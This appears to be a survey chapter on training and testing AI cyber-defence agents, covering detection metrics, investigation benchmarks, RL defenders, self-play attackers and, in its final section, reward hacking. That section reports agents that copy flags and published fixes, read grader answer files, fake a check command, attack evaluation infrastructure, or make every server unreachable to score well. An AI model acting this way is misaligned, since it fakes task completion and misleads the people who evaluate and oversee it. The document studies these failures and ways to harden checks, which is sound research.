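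Trainers who use a balanced set should measure the false-alarm rate separately, on a large number of harmless events. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. A simple detection rule can process that many quickly, but an agent that costs $2 per event would cost $600,000 to test once.

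Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to analyze false alarms as closely as successful detections. This is also good advice for trainers, because false alarms with a common cause are much easier to remove than those with unrelated causes.

### Errors in public datasets

Researchers without access to company logs rely on public datasets, some of which contain serious mistakes. In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined CICIDS2017, a popular collection of network traffic with staged attacks. They found faults in how its makers had generated the traffic, grouped it into connections and labeled it. They rebuilt or relabeled more than 20% of the records. A detector trained on the original labels learns some of these mistakes, and one scored against them loses points when it judges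 a mislabeled event correctly.

A dataset can have accurate labels and still give misleading scores. Axelsson objected to a 1998 evaluation whose results suggested that low false-alarm rates were possible. The developers of the tested systems had received practice data very similar to the test data, so the evaluation hardly tested how the systems would treat unfamiliar harmless activity.

The mix of cases matters as well. *RedChronos* (2025), a paper on detecting employees who misuse their access, compares its system with seven others on a public dataset called CERT r4.2. One of them, Audit-LLM, has a precision of 94.3%, detects 95.8% of the malicious cases and wrongly flags 3.7% of the harmless ones. Anyone can work out from three such figures what share *s* of the test cases must have been malicious:

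s / (1 − s) = precision / (1 − precision) × false-alarm rate / detection rate.

For Audit-LLM the result is 0.64, so about 39% of the test cases were malicious. In Epp's stream of a million events, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 37,000 false alerts a day while finding the same ten attacks, for a precision of 0.03%.

Applying the formula to the seven systems' figures gives a share of malicious cases that ranges from 39% to 71%, although the comparison was supposed to use identical data. The figures can't all describe the same test cases counted in the same way, so the ranking of the systems is doubtful.

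### Replaying attacks and planting decoys

Trainers who stage an attack on test machines can save the logs and mix them with a month of ordinary logs. Epp thinks defenders invest far too little in such replays, which work particularly well for testing detection rules. A good rule should fire on the attack logs and not on the ordinary ones. This check has the same form as the differential test for a PoC, and a program can run it over saved logs without human help.

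A rule can pass a replay and still miss slightly different versions of the same attack. If the attacker's program was called "update7.exe" in the recording, a rule that looks for that name will catch the recorded attack but may miss it once the program is renamed. A patch that blocks only the original PoC has the same weakness. Trainers can stage the attack again with different names, tools and timing, and keep some versions out of training for testing.

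The ordinary logs may also contain a real intrusion that nobody noticed, in which case the check would penalize an agent for finding it. If the staged attack comes from a machine that appears nowhere else in the logs, the agent can learn to look for unfamiliar machines instead of attacks.

Decoys such as Epp's planted passwords supply labels on a live network, although a backup program or an administrator's inventory scan may also open a decoy file. A touched decoy is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than an untouched decoy is of no intrusion. If 5% of the passwords stored on a network are decoys and an intruder tries passwords at random, the chance that the intruder has used a decoy is 23% after five attempts and 64% after 20. An intruder who recognizes decoys, or needs only one password, may never use a decoy.

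Trainers could use decoys to score threat hunting if they remove the decoys' alarms from the logs beforehand, so that the agent can't simply read them. The agent would then have to find the intruder from other traces, and trainers could check its answer against the alarms.

### Investigating staged attacks

Wu, Velazco and colleagues used staged attacks to build a large test of attack investigation. They took logs from the Microsoft cloud account of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses for product demonstrations. The account has simulated staff activity and a full set of security monitors. The researchers carried out eight attacks there, each modeled on a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. The resulting log database has 57 tables.

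They generated questions from the alerts that the monitors had raised:

1. For each attack, a program draws a graph that links every alert to the accounts, devices and addresses it mentions.
2. The program picks two alerts and an item connected to the second one, for example an internet address.
3. A language model writes a question that describes the first alert and asks for that item.
4. The tested agent searches the database with its own queries and submits an answer.

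This produced 7,542 questions, of which the researchers use 589 for testing. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it mentions something from the path between the two alerts. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the one after it. A wrong answer earns less than 0.67, however long the path is.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.487. GPT-4o reached 0.293. The partial credit makes these figures somewhat higher than the share of questions each model answered correctly.

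A language model judges whether an answer is correct, because agents often write a sentence when the expected answer is only an address, and a simple text comparison would reject the sentence. Wu and colleagues checked 132 submitted answers by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them. The judge rejected all 76 wrong answers, so its true false-accept rate is probably below 4%.

That figure depends on what counts as correct, though. The judge accepts an answer that names two addresses if one of them is right. The researchers consulted security experts, who approved of this because narrowing a search to two addresses helps an analyst. In RL, the same rule would reward an agent for listing more candidates in each answer. Trainers would need to limit the number of candidates or deduct points for wrong ones.

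The researchers also tested the agent without access to the alerts, which is closer to threat hunting. They used GPT-4o with a limit of 15 steps.

| Tables the agent could search | Logs from around one attack | Logs from all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |
| Alerts and other logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Other logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |

The agent did worst without the alerts. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers made the questions, because every answer appears in the alert tables. The test is also easier than real hunting in that the agent learns from each question that an attack took place and where to start looking, and the answer is never "nothing happened". An agent could therefore score well and still raise many false alarms on a network that isn't under attack.

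Wu and colleagues recommend their environment for RL but did not run RL in it themselves. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o raised its average reward only from 0.293 to 0.298. The training and test questions come from the same eight attacks, and the researchers warn that a model could remember paths from training. They chose a split that reduces the overlap, but only a test on an entirely new attack would show whether the agent has learned to investigate.

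### Questions about reports and timelines

Some tests are easier to run because they leave out the search. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives models multiple-choice questions about documents that analysts read, either reports of what malware did in a sealed test machine or published reports on attackers' methods.

A question can have several correct options. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the benchmark reports both the share of questions answered exactly and the Jaccard score, which divides the number of options in both the model's answer and the key by the number in either. If a question has ten options and the key is A, C and E, a model that chooses A and C scores 2/3, and a model that chooses all ten scores 3/10. The Jaccard score therefore discourages the long lists that Wu and colleagues' judge would accept.

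The scoring program introduces no errors, but the answer key can contain them. A language model acting as an experienced analyst wrote both the malware questions and their possible answers. Models trained on such questions would learn to repeat that model's mistakes. The malware reports are also long, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The developers of the small models left out the malware half of the benchmark because they had trained their models on texts of at most 8,000 tokens.

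Forensic investigators write an account of an incident, which is harder to score than a choice from a list of options. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) published timelines from Windows 11 computers with ground truth. They recommend scoring a model's account with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text.

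These measures always give the same result for the same text, but they would make a poor reward. "The attacker deleted the logs at 09:14" and "The administrator deleted the logs at 09:14" share six of their seven words but describe very different situations. A correct account in different words could score much lower than a wrong one that changes a single word. It would be better to have the model report specific facts, such as the time of the first login and the account used, and compare each with the record.

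### Verdicts from customers

Microsoft has tested an agent on real networks, at a larger scale than any staged dataset. Freitas and Gharib describe the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which runs for tens of thousands of organizations. It starts from an incident that other software has ranked as important and gathers the logs around it. It then looks for evidence for and against possible explanations, and raises a new alert only if it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts missed. This is easier than hunting without any leads, because each incident already has at least one alert.

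Over 120 days, customers at 208 organizations, at most about 1% of the agent's users, graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Chance alone would shift that figure by only two or three points, but how customers chose and judged the alerts matters more. The true precision is higher than 80.1% if they mainly graded alerts that annoyed them, and lower if they tended to approve any alert that sounded plausible.

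The grades don't show how many attacks the agent missed. It raised a new alert in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, so customers had nothing to grade in the other 85%. Some of those incidents had no alert because the system is designed to drop a finding when the language model repeatedly produces invalid output. This protects customers from unsupported alerts, but it may also drop findings about real attacks.

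To measure misses, Freitas and Gharib needed a test where they knew what the agent should find. They report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real attacks found. The agent scored 0.78 offline with GPT-5.4 and 0.66 with GPT-4.1, while a simpler baseline scored 0.52. An F1 of 0.78 can mean that precision and recall are both 78%, or that precision is 95% and recall only 66%. Agents with these two sets of scores would suit very different customers, so a designer should ask for both precision and recall.

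Customer verdicts arrive too slowly to be the main reward. Four months of grading produced about enough labels for the cyber attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps. The verdicts are more useful for checking whether an agent trained on staged attacks still works on real networks.

### Sec-Gemini and Project Ire

Epp supports his argument about verifiability by comparing two AI systems from 2025. He says Google's Sec-Gemini reached only about 12% precision when it analyzed forensic timelines, because no program can confirm how log entries fit together into an attack. Microsoft's Project Ire, which decides whether a program is malicious, reached 98% precision and 83% recall on Windows drivers. Project Ire uses software tools to take each file apart, and a separate validator compares the agent's claims with the tools' output. Epp says the two systems used models of the same caliber and the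 verifier explains the difference in results.

Sec-Gemini's developers, by contrast, say the agent achieved "high recall and precision" in finding individual log records on 100 real compromised systems (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025, *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*). They give no percentages in the summary of their talk, and Epp gives no source for his 12%, so his figure needs confirmation. Google nevertheless announced in *A summer of security* that the agent would carry out the first stage of forensic investigations in Timesketch, Google's open-source tool for analyzing timelines.

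Even if both figures are right, the base rate could explain much of the difference. Kantchelian and colleagues write that investigators sift through hundreds of millions of log records. If 100 out of 100 million records belong to an attack, picking records at random gives a precision of 0.0001%, and an agent with 12% precision does 120,000 times better. In a test where half of the drivers are malicious, random picking gives a precision of 50%.

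The same calculation shows how Project Ire might do when malicious files are rarer. If half of the tested drivers were malicious, its 98% precision and 83% recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. If only one in 1,000 drivers were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%, lower than the figure for which Epp criticizes Sec-Gemini.

Project Ire's validator may still help a great deal. To find out how much, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same files with and without the validator and report both false-alarm rates.

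## Training defenders against simulated attackers

In a simulated network, unlike a real one, trainers know exactly which events belong to an attack, because the simulator carries out the attacker's actions and records which machines the attacker controls at every moment. A program compares a defending agent's actions with this record, counts the hits and misses, and immediately returns a score. A simple simulation also runs fast enough to train an agent with reinforcement learning (RL) over millions of steps.

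### The standard setting

Most researchers use much the same setup, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. A defending agent looks after a network of machines, one or more attackers follow fixed rules, and some simulators add ordinary users. The agent repeats this loop:

1. The agent receives an observation, for example one bit per machine that shows whether a detector has noticed a compromise.
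2. It chooses an action, such as scanning a machine or restoring it to a clean state.
3. The attacker moves, and the simulator works out the new state of the network.
4. The simulator gives the agent a reward that depends on the state, the action or both.
5. After a set number of steps, for example 100, the simulator resets the network.

The agent is usually a small neural network, not a language model. Training adjusts it to maximize a weighted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less. The learning algorithm treats the attacker as part of the environment, like the machines and the connections between them.

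Designers can give a defender dense or sparse rewards. A dense reward adds or subtracts points at almost every step, like the earlier example with penalties for compromised and restored machines. A sparse reward gives points only when the network reaches a state that matters in itself, such as having no compromised machines. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but changing their sizes can change which action is best, as that example showed.

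### Sparse and dense rewards compared

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much this choice matters in two simulators. In Yawning Titan, the study used a chain of 2 to 50 machines and an attacker that strikes on 90% of steps and never fails. MiniCAGE simulates a company network with 13 machines in three zones. Its attacker takes the shortest route to an important operational server, and its defender has 145 possible actions.

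Agents trained with different rewards can't be compared by their rewards, so the researchers counted compromised machines instead. They included machines that the attacker took and the defender restored within one step, which simulators normally miss. If three machines were compromised during a step but only two at its end, the score for that step is three. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes.

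The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step, and the same average for the worst 5% of results.

| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan, average | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is clean, −1 if it is entirely lost | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
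| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| −1 if the network is entirely lost | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

(The MiniCAGE rewards differ slightly. For example, the −1 applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and the third row is the simulator's own standard reward.)

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards given for a clean network worked far better than the dense rewards. On the 50-machine chain, with the attacker moving first in each step, all 50 agents trained with the clean-network rewards found the best possible policy, compared with none of the 50 trained with dense rewards.

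An attacker may never earn a sparse reward, but a defender earns rewards from the beginning because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. It only has to learn how to keep earning them. With the reward in the last row, however, the defender gets less information as it improves, because it loses the whole network less often. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend sparse rewards that match the real goal and that the agent encounters often enough.

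The result is weaker in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators. The reward for a clean network lowered the average number of compromised machines only from 1.41 to 1.29, and in the worst 5% of results it left 3.11 machines compromised, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. Results also varied more between training runs. The paper's claim that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies therefore holds in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE.

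Small rewards also don't have to distort what an agent learns. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add them without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* a value Φ(*s*), and the agent receives an extra γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. When these payments are added up over an episode of *T* steps, everything in the middle cancels and only

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

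remains. If the last state has the value zero, the total doesn't depend on anything the agent did. Suppose Φ is minus the number of compromised machines. The agent loses points when a machine falls and gets them back by recovering it, so it gains nothing by letting the attacker in repeatedly. With a plain bonus for each recovery, it could.

Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can build such a function for a defender that sees only part of the network. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a related approach in which a language model suggests which machines to repair, and the trainers use its advice to shape the rewards. They discard the language model after training, so it doesn't slow the defender down. On two versions of the CAGE network and against two kinds of attacker, agents trained with the advice learned from less practice than agents trained without it.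 Sparse rewards are expected to be weakest on learning speed, and the comparison between the two approaches remains unsettled.

### When the test differs from the training

*The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 common mistakes. Every paper had at least two, at least in part, and the average was 5.8. About two-thirds of the papers didn't properly examine how much results varied between training runs, and more than half didn't fully account for changes in the attacker, the software or the network.

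The researchers then measured how much some of these mistakes hurt performance. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server, against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way, and against a mixture of the two. The best possible score is zero.

| Defender's training | Tested on the direct attacker | Tested on the wandering attacker | Tested on a mixture |
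|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender that had practiced only against the direct attacker lost more than five times as many points when the attacker took a different route through the same network. In this test, practicing against both attackers improved the defender's worst result from −104.1 to −79.2, but its score against the mixture of the two barely changed. It also did worse against each attacker than the defender that had practiced only against that one.

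The order of moves mattered almost as much. A defender that always moved first in training scored −17.2 when tested in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns. When Bates and colleagues randomized the order on their 50-machine chain, even the defender trained with their best reward function left an average of 18 machines compromised, compared with fewer than one under either fixed order.

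Other experiments by McFadden and colleagues show that such mistakes also occur with agents that attack, even though their tasks have clear checks. An agent that looks for flaws in websites found 88.5% of them on sites that don't filter their input but only 41.1% on sites that do. In a test where agents try to disguise malware, choosing actions at random achieved much of the trained agents' performance, so a good part of that performance came from the tools.

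### What the specialists recommend

*Building Better Environments* collects advice from a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. They suggest starting with the smallest version of the problem that still contains its main decisions, then adding realism and checking each simplification against real or emulated machines. Simulated attackers should vary, switch strategies and adapt. The environment should also include simulated users, because without them an agent can learn to protect a network by disrupting normal work.

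The paper also warns against "magic" observations, meaning information that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as an exact list of compromised machines. Trainers can use that list to calculate the reward, because they need the reward only during training. But if the agent can see the list, it learns to rely on something it won't have on a real network.

The specialists also recommend sparse rewards and judging an agent by what happened to the network, such as which machines the attacker reached and how often, instead of by the reward alone. These recommendations aren't independent support for the Turing study, because Bates and Hicks co-wrote that study, the pitfalls review and the workshop paper.

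There is little evidence on how well these agents transfer to real machines. The paper mentions a British defense program that trained an agent in a simulator and moved it to a system of virtual machines and hardware. The program had some success, but the transfer took a good deal of engineering.

### Training both sides together

A defender soon stops learning anything new from a fixed attacker. Trainers can train the attacker too, an approach called self-play. The two agents compete in the simulator, a program scores each one from the record, and the training algorithm updates both before they compete again. Saghir compares this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. No one could say whether a given move was the best one, but the result of each game was always clear.

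*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) shows that defenders badly need better opponents. The researchers froze five published defenders and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to plan attacks against each. Four of the defenders protect a simulated military network called CAGE 4, where higher (less negative) scores are better for the defender.

| Defender | Score against the simulator's usual attacker | Score against the trained attacker |
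|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −2,084 |
| Hierarchical, version 1 | −133 | −850 |
| Hierarchical, version 2 | −941 | −2,242 |
| Independent agents | −171 | −1,717 |

The losses grew by 628% on average. The fifth defender, in a simulator called Cyberwheel, kept less than 1% of its score. These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because few attackers can rehearse against a copy of their victim's defenses for thousands of rounds. Masukawa and colleagues also trained only the attacker and left training both sides together to future work, so the experiment didn't measure how much the defenders would have improved by practicing against that attacker.

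In a review, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an extension of Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim in which attackers and defenders trained together, and the defenders became better at withstanding sophisticated attacks. But they add that researchers have used such agents only in abstract simulations with tens of machines at most. Their own language-model agents competed against each other on more realistic networks but didn't learn from the contests.

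Researchers have gone further in training language models to defend themselves against attacks, which here are texts meant to make a model break its rules. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender, and the outcome of the exchange determines the rewards for both roles. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker at the same time as a varied group of defenders, and reports that the defenders became more robust in tests that were not part of training. Training the attacker against several defenders also produced more diverse attacks than training it against one. These results support training defenders against simulated attackers, but a conversation is much easier to simulate faithfully than a company's network.

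### Testing the limits

Saghir thinks self-play is powerful but gives several reasons to doubt that it solves the defender's problem. One is that the defender learns only about attacks the attacker can produce. His examples are SolarWinds and Log4Shell, two security crises that involved techniques no team was practicing at the time. The MiniCAGE scores suggest that much less novel attacks can also succeed, since a new route through a familiar network was enough to defeat a defender.

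Some defenses don't depend on how the attacker got in. For example, restoring a compromised machine works whether or not the flaw was already known, as long as the defender notices the compromise. *GPT-Red* found improvement in held-out tests, which suggests that defenders can learn something more general than a list of attacks. Self-play can therefore prepare a defender for variations on the attacks it trained against, but there is much less reason to expect the defender to recognize an intrusion that leaves completely new kinds of traces.

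Simulations also leave out details of real networks, and making them more realistic slows training. Bates and colleagues trained their MiniCAGE agents for 2.5 million steps. If each step took five minutes on real machines, the same run would last about 24 years on a single network. Trainers can run many copies in parallel, or start in a fast simulator and finish in a realistic one, but most of the training will still happen in the simplified version.

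Networks also change as companies add software, users and machines. The graph-based agent in *Trident* can work on layouts it has never seen because it represents the network as machines and connections. But it had the largest proportional loss against the trained attacker, so adapting to new networks didn't help it against new opponents. Companies could retrain their agents whenever the network changes, but they would need an up-to-date copy of the network.

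Saghir's objection to the score itself seems the hardest to answer. In MiniCAGE, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode when the defender had trained on the sparse reward for a clean network, compared with 0.03 times under the standard reward. But the sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines, and Bates and colleagues consider this the better policy. The operator of a power plant might well disagree, because the plant's operational server controls its equipment.

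Defensive actions that disrupt the network pose a similar problem. Bates and colleagues found that in MiniCAGE, agents with the sparse reward restored machines less often than agents with the standard one, 66 times per episode instead of 86, although restoring carried no penalty. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse reward restored a machine on all 100 steps, which would make the network unusable for a company. Likewise, the AI defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested on 30 machines earned a perfect score by making every server unreachable.

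Trainers can discourage a defender from blocking everything by also rewarding it for letting legitimate work continue. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this for language models. The defender gets a higher reward for limiting an attack's success when a request is an attack, and for giving a helpful answer when it is harmless. Suppose one defender refuses everything, while another stops 90% of attacks and helps with 95% of harmless requests. If training includes only attacks, the first gets an average reward of 1.0 and the second 0.9. If half of the requests are harmless, the first gets 0.5 and the second 0.925. On a network, trainers can simulate employees and reward the defender when their work succeeds. Someone still has to decide how to weigh an hour of lost work against a stolen file, but trainers can state that choice openly and report the results for attacks and legitimate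 work separately.

Saghir concludes that self-play makes defense "measurably improvable, not verifiably complete", because judging whether the defense is complete requires knowing whether the attacker is. *Trident* supports this conclusion by comparing two attackers, a language model and a conventional RL attacker, each trained against the same frozen defenders. On CAGE 4, the RL attacker increased the defenders' losses by only 36% on average, and against one defender it did worse than the simulator's usual attacker. A tester who relied on it would have judged these defenders fairly solid. Training a new attacker against the finished defender is still a useful final test, and the language model needed only three data-center graphics processors, but a stronger attacker could do more damage than the test shows.

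## Agents that satisfy the check without doing the task

The AI defenders that made every server unreachable earned a perfect score even though nobody could use the network. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an agent earns the reward without doing the intended task. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US standards agency NIST, uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

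A check on a single exploit or patch is much more exact than a network score, but it covers only part of what the agent did. The agent may have found the answer outside the task or in the test environment, or it may have interfered with the scoring.

### How agents get their flags

Because a flag check ignores the agent's method, a correct flag doesn't show that the agent attacked anything. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, investigated this with the records of 1,435 attempts, in which six language models worked on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four public collections. They examined each run in four steps:

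1. A program finds where the flag first appeared: in output from the target, in an outside source or in the model's own reasoning.
2. A language model looks for an earlier step in which the agent really attacked the target. A second model from another company repeats this work.
3. If the flag came from the target without such a step, the researchers count it as unsupported.
4. People examine every flag that first appeared in the model's reasoning, to learn whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

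The agents obtained 1,056 correct flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as people confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it where the environment exposed it | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, or got it in some other or unclear way | 3 | 0.3% |

The unsupported flags, shown in the last three rows, add up to 16.2%. Security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs again without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had occurred and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had. If the researchers were right in every disagreement, the unsupported share would rise by only about three percentage points. On very easy challenges, even a person can't always tell a shortcut from the intended solution.

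Milner and colleagues then gave credit only for flags that followed an attack. This lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. The rule also denied credit for 115 flags that models worked out legitimately. Crediting those would reduce the average drop from about 20 points to about 12.

The unsupported runs could do more harm in training. CTF-Dojo, for example, trains agents on 486 runs that it verified only by their flags. If 16.2% of these were unsupported too, about 79 of them would train the model to get a flag without an attack. In RL the share would probably grow, because reading an exposed flag takes less work than breaking in and earns the same reward. Trainers can't easily filter out such runs. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looks for keywords in the command that produced the flag, and it marked 28.2% of the real attacks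 and 29.0% of the unsupported cases.

### Answers from outside the task

In one run of the flag study, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target because the network connection failed. It went to the organizers' public code repository, found their written solution and took the flag from it. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Both environments were faulty, so the agents could earn the reward only by taking a shortcut. NIST found four similar cases in its own runs of the Cybench challenges, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by nine other models.

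Patching tasks have a bigger problem with published answers, because designers usually build them from bugs that developers have already fixed. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* lists cases from ordinary bug repairs in five Python projects. One agent, assigned to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read the code. Others downloaded the corrected source file or read the developers' discussion of the change. Le and colleagues observed the same behavior in vulnerability repair, where agents searched the web for the bug report number and retrieved the fix verbatim.

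Better patch tests can't catch an agent that copies a known fix, because the fix is usually correct and passes the PoC replay, the developers' tests and an expert's review. A sensible defender would look up a known fix too. But a model that earns rewards this way practices searching for fixes, which won't help with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

### Answers left in the environment

Most of the unsupported flags, 151 of 171, came from challenges that exposed the flag directly. A designer can often repair such a challenge by moving the secret. Finding the exposure is harder, because only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. A designer who tests a challenge with one model may see a legitimate solution and miss the shortcut another model takes.

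When the fix leaks in a patching task, it is usually through the project's version history, because the copy of the project prepared for a test may include later versions of the code that contain the fix. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that copied the developers' fix from a project's history. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Poolside reports that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable to cheating through leaked history or web searches. Poolside removed the history before measuring its scores.

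Log analysis tasks can leak answers too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte service log. An honest solution takes about eight steps. The agent instead found a list of the answers in a folder of data meant for the grader and copied them in two steps.

### Interference with the scoring

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. The check runs a standard command that lists the resolutions. An agent replaced the command with a script that prints the three expected lines, and passed without setting up a display.

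AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's cheating rates for cyber evaluations, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and their methods included attacking the test infrastructure, searching for answers online and guessing. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the evaluation was scored.

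### How many tasks are open to shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues took 1,968 tasks from five collections of general command-line work and told three models to pass the checks without doing the tasks. The models could read the task descriptions but not the checks. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A language model sorted real solutions from shortcuts, and people who reviewed the first 49 of these tasks found no mistakes in its verdicts.

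This 16% is the share of tasks with an opening that a determined agent can find. The similar figure in the flag study is the share of successes that came from shortcuts when nobody had told the agents to cheat. An ordinary agent may never look for an opening, but RL gives it many chances to find one by accident. If an agent finds a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, there is a 15% chance that at least one attempt in a group of 16 finds one. On a task too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the attempts that used a shortcut would succeed, so they would receive all the reinforcement.

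Thaman looked for signs of this effect in 13 models, using multi-step tasks such as log analysis and data processing. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a base model, which DeepSeek trained further mainly on examples for V3 and with RL for R1-Zero. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. All of their training after the base model differed, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Thaman's rates for individual kinds of task are less reliable. One of them is 0.4% for V3, but the paper describes at most 95 scored results per model for each kind, so a single shortcut would give a rate above 1%.

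Agents also cheat more on harder tasks. When Thaman lengthened the honest solutions but left the shortcuts unchanged, the cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers should therefore expect the most cheating on the hard tasks where they most want progress. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and attributes the differences between models largely to training methods, including alignment training.

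### Xiaomi's remedies

Xiaomi's engineers noticed in early experiments that their model tended to take shortcuts. They used these cases to write training examples in which the model recognizes its faulty reasoning and returns to the task, and then worked on the environments.

Before RL began, the engineers removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution. They cut each project's history off at the assigned version, blocked network access to published fixes and told the model not to look for existing solutions. Then they had a dedicated agent search the cleaned environments for remaining shortcuts, starting from the ones they already knew. It found many new ones. The engineers closed these and repeated the search until the agent found no working shortcut in any environment.

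They still audited the model's attempts throughout training, because the model changes as it trains and may find shortcuts that the searching agent missed. In most coding tasks, the patch grader gives zero reward for proven copying. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass, one of them with a copied fix. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.25, and training reinforces the copy as strongly as the three honest repairs. With it, the average falls to 0.19, and training discourages copying because the copy's reward of zero is below that average.

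Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. This is a good result, but it excludes any cases the grader missed, and the engineers don't say how many there were. In a training step of about 25,000 attempts, 2% would be 500. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly relied on workarounds, such as changing configuration just for the evaluation, but the engineers give no figures. They describe the cleaning for coding tasks, but their crash-matching check for cyber tasks also needs it, because the check would accept a published PoC that the agent had copied.

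### Hardening a check with three agents

Zhong and colleagues automate the search for shortcuts and the repair of the check with three AI agents.

1. A "hacker" tries to pass the check without doing the task. It can read the check's code and has up to three tries per round.
2. A "fixer" changes the check so that the shortcut no longer works.
3. A "solver" does the task honestly. If it fails, the program discards the fixer's change.
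4. The next round begins with the improved check. The process stops when the hacker fails three times in a row, or after ten rounds.

The researchers tested the hardened checks with models stronger than the one that had done the hardening. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, known tricks worked 62% of the time against the original check and never against the hardened one. On 77 varied command-line tasks, hardening reduced the success rate of known tricks from 50% to 39%, so they still often worked. When a stronger model had to find its own shortcuts on these tasks, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The hardened checks also rejected more honest work, and the success rate of honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%.

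For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a stored reference solution to save computation. The fixer then blocked a standard method that most honest solutions use but the reference doesn't, and the final check rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers used a model to relax two of the defenses, the check accepted 92 to 98% of honest attempts and still stopped all the tricks.

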